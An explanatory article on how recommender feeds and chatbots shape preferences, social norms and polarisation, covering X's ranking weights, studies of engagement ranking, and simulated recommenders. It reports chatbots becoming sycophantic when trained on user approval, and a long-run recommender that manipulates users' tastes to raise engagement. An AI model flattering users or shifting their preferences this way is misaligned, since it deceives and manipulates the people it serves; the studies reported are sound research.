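# How AI shapes preferences, social norms and self-perception, and how it can amplify bias, exclusion and polarisation

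## How recommendation and generative systems influence people

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) use such systems to fill their feeds, and Amazon and Netflix use them to suggest what to buy or watch. A generative system produces new material. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes replies, suggestions and classifications. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Researchers have asked whether recommender and generative systems change what people want, what they believe others do and approve of, and how they judge themselves. A related worry is that the systems strengthen existing biases, leave some groups out and turn political camps against each other.

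### Preferences, norms and self-perception

A person's revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, and her stated preference is what she says she wants. Someone who finishes a bag of crisps every evening but tells her doctor she would like to eat better has a revealed preference for crisps and a stated preference for eating better.

A platform that treats a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same relies on revealed preference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead asked Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Economists have usually given more weight to behaviour, because survey answers may fail to predict what people do, and people may give the answers they think the researcher wants. The argument for asking is that people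 do a lot online with little thought. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and industry veterans, places users' actions on a scale from impulsive (resharing a link without opening it) to deliberative (writing a long comment, filling in a survey). It adds that many actions are ambiguous, since people comment both on posts they like and on posts they dislike. So it is far from clear that either measure captures what somebody "really" wants, and a gap between the two does not by itself show that a platform has tricked anyone.

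A system's choices can also change what a person wants, which is called an induced preference shift. For example, a viewer who was indifferent to cooking may become keen on it after months of recommended cookery videos.

Social norms are beliefs about a group. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most members do, and a prescriptive norm, which psychologists often call "injunctive", is a belief about what most members approve of. *Beyond social cues*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination among Latino day labourers, illustrates the difference with masks. A shopper who notices that most customers in a store are wearing one has picked up a descriptive norm. If she also thinks that people expect her to wear one to protect the community, she holds a prescriptive norm. According to *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, people use descriptive norms as a shortcut when a situation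 is new or unclear, while prescriptive norms influence them because they want to stay on good terms with others. Both kinds of belief can be wrong. In pluralistic ignorance, for example, people mistakenly think their private views differ from everyone else's.

Self-perception is how a person judges their own conduct, body, abilities or identity. For example, a man might think over a quarrel with his brother and conclude that he was in the right, or a girl might look through photographs of her classmates and decide that she is too heavy.

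### How a platform ranks a feed

The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Moehring and colleagues divide the process into four steps. The platform removes posts that break its rules, narrows what may be billions of remaining items to a manageable set of candidates, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order for other reasons, such as preventing one account from filling the whole screen.

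The scoring step matters most for what people see. In its common form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives this formula for X. X kept the additive form in the new version of its system that it published in January 2026. Facebook's 2018 ranking used the same basic formula, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the person posting.

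An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. For a certain user, a friend's holiday photo has a 10% predicted chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A provocative political remark has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. It scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 and goes on top. If the platform cuts the weight of a reply to 2, the photo scores 0.12, the remark scores 0.08, and the order flips, although nothing about the user or the posts has changed. (X has published its real weights.)

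Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts of users' reactions, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. A model makes the forecasts from patterns in past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* summarises the method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. The designers put very little psychology into the model. The predictions are useful across millions of users but not good for any single post: on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

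Companies rank by engagement partly because they can measure it. Nobody can observe whether seeing one post made a user more likely to be a satisfied customer next year, but a platform can record whether the user clicked on it. YouTube ranked by clicks until about 2012, found that this rewarded misleading thumbnails, and moved to expected watch time. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out that longer viewing also meant more advertising, and that both explanations for the change can be true. Platforms also use some survey answers in their rankings, but Milli and colleagues call this use minimal.

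### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains it further. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

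Developers can measure how much users like a chatbot's replies through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or other reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, used the heart emoji that people could attach to a reply, partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart. The team trained a model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get one, then used that estimate as a reward when training the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and its tone became more "bubbly".

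Similarly, in a feed, a model predicts a user's reaction and the company decides how much weight to give that prediction. But a feed ranks posts anew for each user, whereas training on hearts changes the chatbot for everyone, including people who never rate anything. If users prefer agreement, such training can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant.

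### Four routes of influence

Feeds influence people by selecting which posts they see, without changing the wording. People draw conclusions about the world from that selection, so a feed can give a false impression of a group even when every post is genuine. In four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement-based ranking showed too much moral and emotional political content favouring the user's own side. Participants then overestimated how common such posts were, which was associated with a stronger intention to write some themselves.

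Writing assistants suggest words while the writer is still deciding what to say. Accepting a suggestion takes less effort than thinking of an alternative, so the writer may express a view she would otherwise have expressed differently or not at all. If many people rely on the same model, the result can be homogenisation, a loss of variety in what people write, say or choose.

Chatbots can also influence people by advising them on personal matters, such as whether to leave a job or who was at fault in an argument. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, examined conversations in which people sought personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships, in a passage that the software developer Simon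 Willison quoted in May 2026.

A feedback loop forms when a system learns from behaviour that it has changed. People pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position, but the system records the click as evidence of taste. The accounts people follow can also reflect the system's earlier influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that after users switched the algorithm off, they kept following accounts they had started following while it was on. Some users influence the loop deliberately. A 12-year-old in *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions* described liking posts to see more of the same. The loop makes it hard to tell from a platform's records which tastes users already had and which the system produced. It can also contribute to bias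 amplification, where a system's output, or its users' judgement, becomes more biased than the data or people it learned from.

### Polarisation and the filter bubble

"Polarisation" has two common meanings. Polarisation of opinions, or ideological polarisation, means that political camps move further apart on issues such as taxes or abortion. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. One can grow without the other. McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024) note in *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* that groups may keep or even moderate their positions while coming to dislike each other more. Scholars disagree about whether opinions in the United States have polarised. Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026) describe in *The evolving study of political polarization* how some scholars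 think survey data show voters growing more extreme, while others think the same data show voters sorting themselves into the party that already fitted their views.

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each group from 0 (most cold and negative) to 100 (most warm and positive), with 50 as neutral, and researchers subtract each respondent's rating of the other side from the rating of their own. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that the average gap fell from 53.4 to 47.2 points among American Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans after a conversation with a chatbot. A gap can narrow because people warm to the other side or because they cool towards their own, so researchers also need to compare each rating before and after. In this study, most of the change came from people warming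 to the other side.

McMurtrie and colleagues consider the thermometer vague because it reduces a complicated feeling to one number. Other surveys ask whether opponents are honest or selfish, or how the respondent would feel if their child married one. These measures agree only partly. In one review that McMurtrie and colleagues cite, ratings of warmth, trust and character traits correlated at between 0.44 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Results also depend on whom people rate. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* used ratings of politicians such as Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and people often dislike the other side's leaders more than its voters. Affective polarisation also varies by country. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) lists Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya as high and Japan and the Netherlands as low,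 which is a reason to be careful with findings from American users alone.

According to the filter-bubble hypothesis, a ranking system that learns a user's tastes will increasingly show her content she already agrees with, which hardens her views and increases polarisation. Later experiments tested parts of this hypothesis.

### How to read the results

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Random assignment matters because people who choose a chronological feed probably differ from those who do not, for example in age or interest in politics. It evens out such differences on average, so a later difference between the groups is evidence of the feed's effect. Dropouts can still bias the comparison. About 6,000 people completed the first survey and 4,965 the last, and those who had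 to change feeds left slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), so the researchers had to check that the losses did not explain their results.

They also preregistered the study, publicly recording their plan in advance. This guards against trying many comparisons and reporting only those that worked, and it makes failed predictions visible. Milli and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that Twitter's engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious than a chronological one. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

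The same effect can look larger as a relative increase than in percentage points. Among X users who started on the chronological feed, about 77% of those who stayed on it used X no less than before, against 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The reported difference was 5.2 percentage points, or nearly 7% in relative terms. The gap between the two measures is much wider for rare events. If one chatbot reply in a thousand gets a heart, Meta's 28% increase amounts to about three extra hearts per ten thousand replies.

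For scales without natural units, researchers measure effects in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely answers usually spread within a group. Switching to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The change is hardly noticeable for one individual, but it may still matter across millions of users.

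Every such figure is an estimate, and its 95% confidence interval shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The interval for the 0.14 SD effect ran from 0.03 to 0.25, which excludes zero, but the effect could be tiny or fairly substantial. Users who switched the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, showed a change of −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01. Researchers call that result "not significant" because the interval includes zero, but it is also compatible with a small real drop, so it doesn't prove that switching had no effect.

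Finally, not all participants kept to their assigned feed. Browser software showed that 89% of those who installed it were on the assigned feed, and 85% of the full sample said they had used theirs always or most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues still compared all participants by assigned feed, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Excluding those who switched would undo the randomisation, because people who return to their old feed may well be the ones most attached to it. The estimate therefore measures the effect of being assigned a feed, which is usually somewhat smaller than the effect of using it.

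## What X's ranking learns from clicks and replies

Engagement-based ranking gives people what they want only if their engagement is a good sign of what that is. Researchers have tested that assumption closely on X, where a browser extension can copy a user's feed without the company's help and the company has published parts of its ranking formula. Two audits compared the posts the algorithm chose with what the same users said they wanted or cared about.

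### Asking users about their own feeds

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. An extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw these twenty or so tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was attacking the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

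The researchers included chronological tweets because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows furious pundits will see angry tweets in any feed. The same problem weakened claims that YouTube's algorithm led viewers down "rabbit holes", since later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links. But a ranked feed could be angrier than a chronological one simply because users prefer the angrier tweets and have no other way to ask for them, so the researchers also asked users what they wanted to see.

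The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD). The ranked political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Labels from GPT-4, an LLM, gave similar results for the same tweets, so the pattern probably doesn't come from partisan readers misjudging what the tweeters meant.

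Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). The complaint that engagement ranking overrides people's wishes is therefore supported for political tweets, but has very little support for other tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed increased the total time people spent on the platform, not specifically the time they spent on political tweets.

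The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, with 56% Democrats against 43% in a national election survey. Participants also had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. Feelings reported right after reading a tweet may fade within hours, so measuring lasting effects on political attitudes requires experiments that change people's feeds for weeks.

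### Comparing feeds with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, studied people's values, which are more stable than their fairly quick judgements about whether they want to see a tweet. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how important each person considered 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature. An extension collected each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts available from the accounts they followed.

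The researchers used an LLM to label the values that each post expressed. They had fine-tuned it on labels written by people, who often disagree about which values a post expresses. One reader might see a call for tighter border controls as concern for security, while another might see a wish for dominance. The labelling system therefore took differences between individual raters into account. The researchers then estimated, for each value, whether followed accounts' posts expressing it were more or less likely to reach the For You feed. Posts about following rules, societal security and tradition were more likely than average to reach it, and posts about caring and dependability were less likely.

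The researchers compared people with feeds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values correlated at 0.302 with the values common among the accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. Both confidence intervals were narrow and excluded zero.

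How big is −0.150? For 19 values without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 1140

where d is the number of places between a value's position in one ranking and its position in the other. If the rankings are unrelated, the typical gap (the root mean square of d) is 7.7 places. A correlation of 0.302 brings it down to 6.5, and −0.150 raises it to 8.3. So people follow accounts that fit their values moderately well, and the algorithm's selection then leans a little the other way. It is a long way from turning anyone's values upside down.

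The mismatch between users' own values and the values the algorithm amplified was mostly found among Democrats. The correlation between the two was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, although both groups were equally well matched to the accounts they followed. A preregistered replication found −0.199 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.037 for Republicans. It therefore supports the mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties, but not the mismatch for Republicans. Users did not seem to notice how poor the fit was. When asked which values the algorithm favoured, even Democrats gave answers that correlated slightly positively with their own values.

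### The reply loop

Epstein and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that people mostly like and repost what they agree with, but also reply in order to argue. For 24 hours after collecting the feeds, they logged what participants liked, reposted and replied to. Likes and reposts tended to fit users' values, with correlations of 0.254 and 0.408 for Democrats and 0.222 and 0.284 for Republicans. Replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans.

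In the proposed loop, a user replies to a post she objects to, and the model then predicts a higher chance that she will reply to similar posts. The ranking moves those posts up, so she sees more of them and replies again. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but the ranking formula can give a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like.

X publishes its ranking weights only occasionally. Arvind Narayanan noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the company published them separately in 2023 because it adjusts them often and stores them outside the main code. The 2025 release left out the working values. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 weights in it, all with a default value of zero. X published working values again in August 2026. The table takes the 2023 values from *UK* (2025), Amnesty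 International's technical explainer on X and the UK's 2024 riots, and the 2026 values from Social Media Today.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −43 (not interested), −59 (mute), −31 (block) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Under the 2023 weights, a reply counts 27 times as much as a like (13.5 / 0.5), the ratio that Epstein and colleagues cite. Suppose a woman who cares about nature follows a friend and a columnist who mocks climate campaigners. When the friend posts about a river clean-up, the model predicts a 10% chance that the woman will like the post and a 1% chance that she will reply. For a joke by the columnist, it predicts a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

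Friend: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185

Columnist: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.410

The ranking puts a columnist's joke above a post from the user's friend, although she is ten times as likely to like the friend's post. If she replies to the joke and the model raises its estimate of the chance that she will reply to the columnist's next joke to 4%, that joke scores 0.545.

The ratio applies to predictions, so one actual reply doesn't count as 27 actual likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the 2026 code, adds that rare reactions need large weights to affect the total. In the example, the columnist leads by 0.225, but the negative weights would erase that lead if the predicted chance that she will mute him or ask to see less were just over 0.3%. The loop should therefore be strongest for people who argue with posts but rarely do either.

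Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the loop causally. A direct test would change the reply weight for a random group of users and see whether their feeds showed more posts they object to. The evidence about replies is also thin, because only 6.8% of the 961 engagements the team analysed from 149 participants, or about 65, were replies. The weights X was using in autumn 2024, a year and a half after it published the 27-to-1 ratio, are not public.

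Another possible explanation for the party gap is that the algorithm learned more from users as a whole than from each Democrat's own arguments. Across the platform, the posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X might carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with, but declined to choose between the two.

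The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He replied to the coverage that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He says the problem is now largely solved. In July 2026 X began to favour posts between people who follow each other because, according to Bier in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, the replies had come to feel like a "battleground" among strangers. For original posts by these mutual follows, the published code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5. With the August 2026 weights, the columnist's joke scores 0.155, and the bonus raises the friend's post from 0.10 to 0.25, which ranks it above the joke. Bier wrote that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, a figure supported only by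 his own statement.

If Bier is right about the old system, it matters to more people than those arguing on X. After the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X, and mobs attacked mosques and asylum accommodation in the riots that followed. Amnesty International argues that X's ranking formula helped such claims spread by favouring replies so heavily, and it found no sign that the ranking model assessed a post's potential for harm before promoting it. However, Amnesty relied on the 2023 weights and accepts that heavier use during a crisis and ordinary resharing could also explain some of the reach.

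### Ranking by what users say they want

One remedy is to rank posts by whether people say they want to see them. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they already had. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

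Most of the reduction in partisanship and hostility, though, came from showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents. The new feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's own camp, but about as many on the opponents. It made no significant difference to how readers felt about either camp. In effect, people asked for something rather like a filter bubble. The simulation may exaggerate this, because it could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked for engagement. Few of them may have been civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

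Political sides may be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite research by Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences exposed people less to their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. Perhaps people favour their own party deliberately but their own race without meaning to. Or they may be less willing to admit the racial preference in a survey.

Users can also state their values instead of judging individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people in one experiment and 250 in another could set how much each of Schwartz's values counted in their feed. The feeds matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. Epstein told 404 Media that this approach could produce "value echo chambers", which he called scary, but he suspects that many people would ask for variety if given the chance.

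### Can behaviour show what people want?

Some philosophers think that no amount of click data could settle what a person wants. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Brown treats the desires a person endorses on reflection as her own. He also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that preferences cannot be inferred from choices. Someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

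Brown applies this to a person who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. She may enjoy such videos, or it may have caught her eye even though she considers the whole genre a waste of time. She may also have been hate-watching, or her spouse may have started talking to her. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown adds that a pause of this kind hardly counts as a decision. He concludes that a recommender meant to serve people's considered wishes would almost have to ask people what those wishes are.

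Economists who distrust surveys can reply that Twitter's experiments on time spent are better evidence than any questionnaire, because people give up part of their evening when they open the app to watch a political fight but give up nothing when they answer a survey. Some of the dislike that Milli and colleagues found for ranked political tweets could also come from people who don't want to admit that they enjoy seeing their opponents humiliated.

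But people also give up some freedom in order to restrain themselves. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting limits is behaviour, so it meets the economists' own standard, and it suggests that everyday scrolling overstates how much people want to scroll. The main question is then which behaviour better shows what people want when their actions conflict.

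Brown's argument also seems too strong if it means that behaviour carries no information about people's considered wishes. In the data from Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts tracked people's values reasonably well, but replies did not. A platform could get closer to what its users endorse by changing which actions it counts, without surveying them. Surveys can help too. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention, although these answers are scarce and therefore harder to predict than clicks.

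Users could instead try to train the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to start a video but impulsively how long to keep watching. Suppose tempting videos hold her for 10 minutes and useful ones for 4. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will offer the tempting ones unless she starts fewer than 4 in 10 of them, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Less patient users end up with the feed that maximises viewing time. Shirali finds that a "not this" button that takes a little effort to use can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. The model assumes that her interests stay fixed throughout the session, so it doesn't account for recommendations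 that change what she wants.

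## A simulated recommender that changes its users' tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) modelled users whose tastes can change with every recommendation, whereas Shirali's model holds tastes fixed. They asked what a recommender would do if it could benefit from changing those tastes. Nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly, so they used simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly.

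### The parts of the model

A user's preference state, uₜ, is a list of numbers describing her tastes at time t. A matching list, xₜ, describes the item she picks, for example how funny or how political a video is. The reward is the engagement the platform gets from that pick:

rₜ = uₜ · xₜ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the reward is large when a user has a strong taste for politics and the video is very political.

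The recommender's policy is its rule for choosing what to show a user next, given everything it has shown her and she has picked so far. At each step, it shows her a menu of items and she picks one, usually one she values highly. Her preference state then moves from uₜ to uₜ₊₁.

To simulate how users' tastes change, the researchers adapted an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues (2021), in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. For example, someone whose feed is full of country music comes to expect more of it, and she will enjoy her feed more if she learns to like it.

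### Why it can pay to make users easier to please

A recommender that maximises long-run engagement chooses items to make r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … as large as possible. Each term depends on the user's tastes at that moment, which earlier recommendations have helped to form. The recommender can therefore raise the total either by finding items that suit the user's tastes or by changing those tastes, and engagement gained either way is rewarded equally. Changing her tastes can raise the total whenever some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them, or because keen fans engage more than lukewarm ones.

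In an invented example, a platform has gardening videos and gossip videos. A user's taste for gardening starts at 0.6 and her taste for gossip at 0.2. Her engagement in each round equals her taste for the topic shown. Every gossip video raises her taste for gossip by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, while gardening videos don't change her tastes.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total |
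|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gardening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Always gossip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Always gossip, judged by her original taste | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A recommender that looks only one round ahead compares 0.6 with 0.2 and shows gardening every time. Over five rounds, showing only gardening and showing only gossip tie at 3.0. Over six, gossip scores higher, and no mixture of the two topics does better. The recommender can find this strategy by trial and error on the total, without any concept of manipulation. By the end, the user is getting what she now wants, but judged by her original tastes, she has spent six rounds on videos she barely cared for.

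Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They considered a user with two possible states of mind, where the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average reward after the move exceeds the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the move over a long enough horizon. In the illustration, the average is 1.0 after the move and 0.6 without it. Changing her means a few rounds of poor reward at the start, but the higher average afterwards eventually makes up for them.

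### What the simulation found

The simulated content had two features, so the researchers could draw every taste and item as a direction on a circle. Engagement was 1 when an item's direction matched the user's taste, 0 when the two were at right angles and −1 when they were opposite. Items were spread evenly around the circle, and users started with tastes around 130°. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes lay near 80°, and least randomly near 270°. Predictable users engage more, so the recommender could increase engagement by shifting tastes towards those angles.

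Some recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. Others, called myopic, were trained to maximise engagement only at the next step. Each kind was trained both with and without a penalty for changing users' tastes. The figures are totals over a run of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-run, penalty |
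|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Only the first row corresponds to what a platform normally measures, and on it the long-run recommender without a penalty scored best of the four. The second row scores the same items by the tastes users had at the start. There the same recommender scored −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, so on balance its users were consuming items they would have been indifferent to at the start. The third row uses the tastes users would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, and the score is worse still.

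With the penalty, the long-run recommender scored 5.28 by users' current tastes and 6.21 by their original ones. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. Even the myopic recommender without a penalty engaged users more. Oddly, the penalised recommender's items suited users' original tastes better than their current ones, so it was apparently serving tastes they had partly left behind.

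The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise exactly the sum in the last row, so a high sum shows that the training worked but does not show that anyone was better off. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which shifting tastes would benefit the recommender. The result is best read as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

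A real platform has no access to uₜ, but it has logs of what it showed people and what they picked. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on such logs to guess a user's next tastes from her history. They used an assumed rule for how people choose to turn the guessed tastes into a probability for each item on the next menu, and adjusted the network until these probabilities matched the choices users had made.

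To forecast a new recommender's effect before real people use it, the network estimates a user's tastes, the recommender selects a menu, and the computer simulates her choice. The computer adds the menu and the choice to her history and repeats the cycle. Averaging many of these simulations shows how her tastes would probably change.

On logs like those it had learned from, the network did almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of taste change. It was less reliable for the long-run recommender without a penalty, where reliability mattered most. It predicted that this recommender would score 1.28 by users' original tastes and 2.05 by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations, but the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The network underestimated the damage done by this recommender, the worst one, although it still ranked it below the penalised one.

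The method also depends on knowing how people choose. If a user clicks on a political video, the network has to estimate how much the click reflects her taste and how much it reflects a menu with many political videos, and different estimates imply different tastes. The forecasts held up when the researchers gave the network a moderately wrong rule for how users choose, but got worse as the rule got worse. This step also assumes that behaviour reveals preference, so any doubts about that assumption apply here too.

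### The penalty and its baseline

The penalty compares the user's actual tastes with a baseline, meaning a set of tastes that the researchers are willing to trust:

D = Σ (uₜ · xₜ − bₜ · xₜ)

Here bₜ is the baseline taste at time t, and Σ is the sum over all steps. D is the part of the engagement that exists only because her tastes differ from the baseline. In the illustration, with her original tastes as the baseline, the gossip strategy has D = 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8, and the gardening strategy has D = 0.

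Carroll and colleagues used two baselines at once. Write E for engagement by current tastes, O for engagement by original tastes and N for engagement by "natural" tastes. Subtracting a penalty for each gives

E − ν₁(E − O) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁O + ν₂N

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. With both at one third, the three scores count equally, as they did in the experiment. The formula doesn't forbid change. It makes the recommender earn its score by several standards, including some it can't influence.

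Users' original tastes are a crude baseline, because a recommender guided only by them would act to keep those tastes from changing. The researchers' preferred baseline was how a user's tastes would develop if she could see all the available content and choose freely from it. No such user exists, so they approximated this natural change with a recommender that shows items at random.

But a random feed can also change a user's tastes. Suppose the random recommender in the illustration shows gossip in rounds 2, 4 and 6. Her taste for gossip then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in round 3 and to 0.6 in round 5. Judged by these "natural" tastes, the six gossip videos score 2.4 instead of 1.2, and D falls from 2.8 to 1.6. Gardening still wins with equal weights, by 10.8 to 7.6, but the choice of baseline has removed more than a third of the measured influence, even though the platform has done nothing different.

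### Which changes are illegitimate?

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no baseline of this kind can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender giving him a taste for mushrooms, yet the penalty would treat this like any other departure from the baseline. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender must learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, which are much like Brown's second-order desires.

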